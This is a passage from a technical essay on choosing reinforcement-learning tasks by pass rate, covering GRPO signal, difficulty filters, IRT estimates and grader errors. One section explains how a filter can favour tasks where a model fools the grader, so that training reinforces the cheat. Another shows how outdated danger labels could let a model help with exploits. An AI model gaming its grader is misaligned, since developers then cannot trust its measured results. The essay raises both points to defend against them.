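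A better arrangement would let the evaluation team propose a new cut score but require approval from someone who isn't responsible for releasing the model. Both should agree on the cut score and the margin before seeing the new model's results. If someone later finds a faulty test item or a leak, the team may have to recalculate the cut score, but it should report the result under both the old and new scores.

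The record should let another evaluator repeat the calculation. It should include the versions of the items and the test software, the item parameters and linking constants, the token limits and tools, and the size of each part of the margin. It should also list who approved the change and which existing models would move across the threshold. Publishing the items could compromise the test, and some results may be dangerous or confidential, so outside reviewers may need to see a fuller version than the public does.

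In the example, an entry might record that the threshold remains at 160 hours but the cut score rises from 16 to 29 hours because the developer will now test every three months instead of every six. If the developer misses a three-month test, the cut score should return to 16 hours, because the reason for raising it no longer holds.

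## Choosing reinforcement-learning tasks by the current pass rate

A pool of training tasks may change at every step, because the tasks a model can learn from depend on what it can already do. This differs from a cut score, which should change only for a recorded reason.

### From attempts to a training signal

A common algorithm for training on automatically checked tasks is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each task, often eight or 16, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The algorithm then calculates its advantage:

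advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each pass has an advantage of 1.62 and each failure has an advantage of −0.54. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the developer has run eight attempts from which the model learns nothing.

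*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) calls a group of attempts silent if they all pass or all fail. With a pass rate of p and G attempts, a group is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Silent groups with 8 attempts | Silent groups with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

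Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table, because 16 attempts at one task use as much compute as eight attempts at each of two tasks. At a 95% pass rate, two groups of eight produce 0.67 mixed groups on average, while one group of 16 produces 0.56.

### Where the likeness to item information ends

Item information also peaks at a 50% pass rate, since it contains the same factor p(1 − p). For groups of two, the training signal is exactly proportional to item information, because the chance of one pass and one failure is 2p(1 − p). In larger groups, the two can differ. Sha and colleagues prove that the squared advantages in a mixed group always add up to one less than the group size, so they total 7 in a group of eight whether one attempt passed or four. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the variance, so the pass rate affects only how often a group is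 mixed. At a 10% pass rate, an item gives 36% of the information it would give at 50%, but a group of eight gives 57% of the training signal.

Other algorithms weight the groups differently. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a small reasoning model from Zyphra. For most of its reinforcement learning, they divided by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, which gives hard tasks more weight. A group with one pass in eight then has 49 times the total squared advantage of a group with seven passes.

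The training signal also doesn't depend on a task's discrimination. A task with a pass rate near 50% will produce a signal, but that signal may be worthless. If a coin toss decides the outcome, the model passes half the time whatever its ability, so the item information is zero. GRPO still gives that task almost the largest signal possible, and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote in the attempts that passed by luck.

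### A derivation that favours the middle

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tried to derive the best pass rate from theory. They start from training that maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its initial behaviour. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best model under this objective has a known form: relative to wrong answers, each correct answer becomes e^(1/β) times as likely as before. On a task with an initial pass rate of p, the divergence between the initial model and the best one is

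D = ln(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues treat D as the amount there is to learn from the task. It is zero if the model always passes or always fails. For pass rates in between, they state that

D ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5, so they recommend tasks of intermediate difficulty.

The inequality is not true in general. Its right-hand side is the first term of a series, which approximates D well only when β is large. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, D is 4.3, but the inequality would make it at least 12.5. At that β, D peaks at a pass rate of about 10%, and the peak moves closer to zero as β gets smaller. This makes sense because a model that is free to move far from its starting point has the most to gain on tasks it rarely solves. But a large possible gain doesn't mean fast learning, since the model has to find some correct answers first. Washbourne and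 colleagues did not include a penalty for moving away from the starting point in the reward, so the derivation would not apply to their training anyway.

Silent groups provide a better argument for the middle range, with better evidence from experiments by Bae and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with 16 attempts per problem. During training, they measured each problem's pass rate from the current attempts, discarded problems whose rate fell outside a chosen band, and drew new ones until the batch was full. The table gives the average score on five maths benchmarks.

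| Problems used | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Selected or ordered by difficulty before training | 26.3–28.4 |
| Only the easy end or only the hard end removed during training | 23.8–25.9 |
| Pass rate above 0% and below 100% | 27.3 |
| 10–90% | 28.4 |
| 20–80% | 29.8 |
| 30–70% | 30.1 |
| 40–60% | 29.9 |

A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 39.6 to 41.8 with the 30–70% band.

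A balanced band seems to help, but the best band is uncertain. Scores on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, move in steps of 3.3 points, so a single problem changes the average by about 0.7, which is more than the difference between the three narrowest bands. Filtering on one side only also gave odd results. Removing only the problems on which every attempt failed lowered the average from 26.3 to 24.9, although those groups of attempts should have had no effect on training. Training also rewarded correct formatting and language, so the groups may still have taught the model something. If they didn't, differences of one or two points may be noise.

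With the narrow 40–60% band, the model beat unfiltered training's best validation result in less than half as many updates. But so many groups fell outside the band that filling each batch took many more attempts, so training could take longer overall.

### Filtering before, between and during training

The simplest option is to filter tasks once, before training starts. For *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a technical report from the Korean company NAVER, the team removed every task that the initial model always passed or always failed. As the model improved, however, tasks that had been hard became easy and stayed in the pool. The team therefore also dropped silent groups during training, and reports a substantial further benefit without giving a figure. Bae and colleagues also did their work at NAVER, so the report does not independently confirm their findings.

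A filter applied before training can use another model's pass rates. In Bae and colleagues' experiment, selecting problems by the pass rates of a stronger 7-billion-parameter model gave a score of 28.4, compared with 26.3 for selection by the initial model's pass rates. The stronger model's pass rates were higher than the initial model's but lower than the fully trained model's, so it may have been a reasonable stand-in for the model halfway through training.

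Filtering questions once, before training, also works better when training is short. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on open-ended questions, with another AI model marking each answer against a list of criteria. They kept 8,000 questions on which the initial model's pass rate was between 20% and 50%. Training took 60 steps of 128 questions, so the model saw each question about once and the pass rates had little time to change.

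Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with two other bands. ArenaHard is a test of difficult prompts and creative writing, and PLawBench tests legal reasoning.

| Pass rates kept | Questions | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
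| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

No band is best on every test. The 10–30% band had fewer than half as many questions, so its weaker ArenaHard results may come from the smaller pool. Leaving out the filter made a bigger difference, lowering the score on hard prompts by 6.8 points, to slightly below the model's score before this training. A different AI model graded those answers, so the scores can't be compared with those in the table, but they support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that having a filter matters more than its exact limits.

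For the first stage, Washbourne and colleagues kept maths problems and puzzles with a pass rate of at most 75%. Between the major stages, they ran the current model on the remaining data and removed the tasks that had become easy for it, which gradually raised the minimum difficulty.

For one stage they used 400 puzzle generators with an adjustable difficulty level d, and so could change the tasks without discarding any. To find a good starting level for each generator, they fitted an IRT curve:

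P = 1 / (1 + exp((d − μ)/s))

Here μ is the difficulty level at which the model passes half the time, and s sets how gradually the pass rate falls as difficulty increases. This is the two-parameter formula with μ as the ability, d as the difficulty and 1/s as the discrimination. The search resembles an adaptive test, but each step uses a group of attempts instead of one. During training, the level rose by one when more than 70% of a group's attempts passed and fell by one when none did.

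ZAYA1-8B's score on the 2026 AIME problems rose from 68.3% to 89.1% over all its reinforcement-learning stages. Washbourne and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so we don't know how much of the gain came from re-filtering.

### Predicting pass rates to save attempts

Filtering during training is accurate but wasteful, because the developer learns that a group gives no training signal only after generating its attempts. DAPO, a popular method of this kind, discards such groups and generates replacements. In Sha and colleagues' runs, it generated 8,256 attempts to get the 3,840 it used.

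Sha and colleagues reduced this waste by predicting which tasks would produce mixed groups. Before training, a smaller model attempted each of 250 maths problems 16 times. They used its results as an initial estimate of each problem's pass rate, which counted for about as much as four attempts by the model in training. They then updated the estimate after each new group of attempts.

Sha and colleagues' method accounts for the uncertainty in each pass-rate estimate. Someone who knows nothing about a task might treat every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which averages to 50%. A group of eight attempts at that task has a 22% chance of being silent (all passes or all failures), compared with 0.8% if the pass rate is known to be 50%. The method therefore prioritizes the task whose pass rate is known.

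During the first ten steps, random selection produced 37.9% silent groups. Selecting tasks using only the model's own results reduced this to 20.4%. Adding initial estimates from the smaller model's results reduced it to 13.8%, and using estimates from a two-parameter IRT model fitted to other models' results reduced it to 12.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from tracking the model's own results. These figures average only three runs, so the gap between the last two methods means little. When Sha and colleagues ran 16 trials each with and without the smaller model's estimates, the estimates reduced silent groups by 55%, with no clear change in final accuracy.

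When used with DAPO, the initial estimates reduced the number of attempts by 10.6% at the same average accuracy. That saved about 875 attempts per run, while preparing the estimates took 4,000 attempts by the smaller model. The smaller model's attempts take less compute and a developer can reuse the estimates, but a single short run might not save as much compute as preparing them took.

Other methods have reportedly achieved larger savings. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small model to predict how hard each task is for the model in training. This method matched the performance of generating and discarding groups while using 31–34% as many attempts. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts pass rates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can use results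 on one task to inform predictions for similar ones, and then sets the number of attempts for each task. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) gives more attempts to tasks with pass rates near 50% and accounts for the uncertainty in each pass-rate estimate.

All these methods have to predict a pass rate that keeps changing. A task that the model failed 16 times early in training might now have a pass rate of 50%. If four of the next eight attempts pass, a simple count over all 24 attempts puts the rate at only 17%. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) warns that methods which track every task separately may lag behind the model like this. Updating the difficulty estimates helps a little. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fits IRT to the criteria that an AI judge uses to mark answers.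 Difficulties re-estimated during training predicted the next step's pass rates with a correlation 1.7 points higher than frozen ones.

### Labels based on a few attempts

A pass rate from eight attempts is also a rough estimate of what the model can do now. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, labelled maths problems as hard if a small model passed them at most 10% of the time. They did this in two independent rounds and measured agreement by dividing the number of problems labelled hard in both rounds by the number labelled hard in at least one.

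| Attempts per problem | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |

The model was the same in both rounds, so all of the disagreement came from chance. The figures depend on how many problems lie near the 10% limit, so another collection of problems might need far fewer attempts.

Labels of "impossible" were just as unreliable. Of 218 problems that Chakma and colleagues excluded because the model had earned no reward on them in training, 116 had at least one correct answer in a later round of 128 attempts. *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the count, so eight failures in eight attempts give an estimated pass rate of 10%. That may be far too high in a pool of very hard tasks, but it doesn't rule out a later success.

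Selection makes these errors worse because it favours tasks the model passed by luck. For example, a pool might contain 900 tasks that the model passes 5% of the time and 100 that it passes 50% of the time. A developer who keeps every task with at least two passes in eight attempts will keep about 52 of the first kind and 96 of the second, so about a third of the selected tasks are much harder than they look. The selected tasks will have an average pass rate of about 43% in the attempts used to select them, but only about 34% when the same model tries them again.

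In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own work. They screened 15 agent tasks with five attempts under each set of conditions and kept seven. With five attempts, one different outcome changes the pass rate by 20 percentage points. Because they used these results to choose the tasks, they treat statistics on the seven as a description of the set, not as independent evidence that the screening worked.

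Mislabeling tasks seems to do limited damage to training. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of a difficulty filter, one removing 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. Accuracy on new problems differed by less than one point. They ran each version five times, too few to measure an effect that small, and used one small model. Still, a developer who mislabels a task usually wastes only a few attempts, so running 242 attempts per task would rarely make sense.

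The labels matter more when researchers draw conclusions from them. An earlier study described some problems as unlearnable, but Chakma and colleagues found that performance on those problems did improve, at about a third of the rate for the learnable ones. The set also depended on how they combined five training runs. If one run without reward was enough to exclude a problem, 74 remained, but if all five runs had to agree, 228 did. Pooling all the attempts into one estimate is more reliable than combining separate verdicts. With 128 attempts per problem, pooling gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting the attempts into four blocks and labeling a problem hard only if it was hard in every block gave 0.79.

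### Grading errors on very hard and very easy tasks

More attempts don't help if the grader is wrong. The table assumes a grader that accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones.

| True solve rate | Measured pass rate | Share of passes that are spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 2% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 0.1% |

GRPO makes the problem worse. In a group of eight attempts, a single pass has an advantage of 2.5, while each of four passes has 0.9. In the version used for ZAYA1-8B, the advantages are 7 and 1. Training therefore most strongly reinforces lone passes, which are the most likely to be spurious, so methods that favour hard tasks need better graders.

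Wrongly failed answers cause the same trouble when the pass rate is high. If a grader rejects 2% of correct answers and the model solves a task 99% of the time, about two thirds of the recorded failures are actually correct answers. Washbourne and colleagues report that small grading errors can dominate the remaining signal as a model nears the top of its training distribution. When ZAYA1-8B stopped improving, they could usually trace the cause to tasks that were too easy, tasks that were impossible within the allowed length, or faults in the grader or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

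An error rate of 2% may be optimistic when an AI model grades the answers. Zhang and colleagues compared several AI judges with human decisions on 100 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. The judge they used for training wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed one, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. So the choice of judge also changes which questions fall inside a pass-rate band. But swapping the training judge for a smaller or stricter one made little difference to the final model, perhaps because the 20–50% band leaves out the hardest questions, where false passes matter most.

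A pass-rate filter can select for loopholes. If a task has no honest solution but the model fools the grader in 30% of its attempts, the task looks ideal for training. The algorithm then reinforces the trick, so the cheating changes the model as well as distorting the measured pass rate. Once the model nearly always succeeds, the filter removes the task as mastered.

Developers can reduce the risk by checking passes on the hardest tasks with a second, stricter grader. This takes little work because there are few passes to check. In 1,000 attempts at tasks with a 1% solve rate, the grader in the table would record about 30 passes, of which only ten would be real.

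### Tasks that the model may forget

When a developer drops a task because the model passes it 98% of the time, nobody measures that task again. If later training weakens the skill the task requires and the pass rate falls to 60%, the task is useful again, but its last recorded pass rate is still 98%.

HyperCLOVA X THINK had a similar loss. Its reasoning got slightly worse when it was trained on human preferences after being trained to reason. Mixing both kinds of task in every batch preserved the gains from each. The preference stage had left out reasoning tasks entirely, so the result doesn't show how much a model forgets when a filter removes only the easiest tasks.

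*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) builds re-checking into task selection. It sorts tasks into bins by the initial model's pass rate and estimates how much signal each bin provides. The uncertainty in each estimate grows over time, so the method eventually retries a bin that had stopped giving a signal. A rule that always picked the bin with the best estimate would rarely retry one. ZAYA1-8B's puzzle generators have a partial safeguard, since their difficulty can fall again, but only after every attempt in a group fails.

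Another option is to keep some mastered tasks in the pool. At a 98% pass rate, all eight attempts pass in 85% of groups of eight, and those groups give no training signal, so the tasks hardly affect the model while it can still do them. If the pass rate drops to 80%, only 17% of groups give no signal, and training on the task resumes automatically. The drawback is the compute spent on groups that give no signal.

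A separate check takes less compute. One attempt at each of 200 mastered tasks should produce about 196 passes if the average pass rate is still 98%, and about 180 if it has fallen to 90%. That difference is much too large to be chance. The average could stay high even if the model lost one narrow skill, so the sample should cover each subject and the developer should check each subject's results separately.

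### When the label is danger

Training data can also include labels for dangerous requests, so that the model learns to refuse them. Some of these labels depend on the model as much as difficulty does. If Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both try to help someone turn the Firefox crashes into an exploit, usually only Mythos 5.1 will produce one that works.

A label that describes the model's answer, such as "The answer would help an attacker," can become wrong when the model improves, because it depends on how good the answer is. A developer might still prefer this kind of label because it avoids needless refusals. A label that describes only the request, such as "The user is asking for a working exploit," doesn't have to change with the model.

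Pass-rate filtering could make an outdated label harder to notice. Suppose a developer rewards safe answers, using a grader that checks only whether an answer would cause harm. A weak model agrees to a dangerous request eight times, but its answers are all useless, so they all earn full marks. Because the marks are identical, the model doesn't learn to refuse, and the filter removes the request because the model seems to have mastered it. Later training in programming may make the model's answers useful enough to cause harm. A grader that checked whether the model had tried to help would have failed all eight answers. The model wouldn't learn from those identical marks either, but a developer who looked at them would see the problem.

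An out-of-date difficulty label wastes a few attempts and is usually corrected when the model next tries the task, but an out-of-date danger label may go unnoticed until a user gets real help with an attack. Developers should therefore base danger labels on what the model is likely to be able to do by the end of training, with the tools its users will have. A low success rate today is weak evidence that later models will fail too. With a = 1, a model at θ = 0 completes a task with b = 3 about 5% of the time, so eight attempts will all fail about two times in three. A successor at θ = 3 completes the same task half the time.

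Developers can use IRT to decide which labels to check first. If ability has risen from 0 in the previous model to 3 in the new one, the new model will mostly succeed at harmful tasks with difficulties between those values, which the previous model mostly failed. The developer could test a version of the new model that doesn't refuse on these tasks, have experts judge whether its answers would really help, and update the labels before training the released version. Tasks that no earlier model completed have no reliable difficulty estimate, so experts would have to use their judgement to choose some of these to check.

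Some labels should change in the other direction. Once nearly everyone has installed the patch for a flaw, explaining how the flaw worked helps students and defenders more than attackers. Each label should therefore record the reason for it and the model, tools and date it refers to. A developer can then tell whether a request became safer because the world changed or only looked safe because an earlier model was weak.

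### Why the training pool cannot measure progress

If a filter works well, the model's pass rate on the selected tasks stays about the same however much the model improves. With the 20–80% band in Bae and colleagues' experiments, the model in training failed about half of its attempts throughout. The later batches were harder, because fixed copies of the model from before and after training both passed less often on them than on the earlier batches. The model had therefore improved, even though its pass rate during training stayed about the same.

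An adaptive test also chooses items to suit the model's current ability, but it can measure progress because its items already have fixed positions on a common scale. A training pool usually lacks such a scale. ZAYA1-8B's puzzle generators come closer, because level 20 produces the same kind of puzzle throughout training. But some generators have solvable levels above 100, while the model rarely solves puzzles from others even at level 0, so an average level across generators would mean little. The model has also practised on puzzles from the same generators, and its progress on them may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

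Selection errors can also look like progress. If a developer picks tasks that the model failed in all eight attempts, the recorded pass rate on those tasks is 0%. But many of them will have a true pass rate of a few per cent, so the next measurement will probably be higher even if the model has learned nothing.

A developer who wants to measure progress therefore needs a separate set of tasks, chosen before the first filter and never used for training. Bae and colleagues held back 1,024 problems for validation. The set should keep tasks the model has mastered, to detect forgetting, and include many that the initial model always fails. A training filter would discard those as too hard, but they leave room to measure improvement. When they become too easy, the developer can add harder tasks and use the old ones as anchors.
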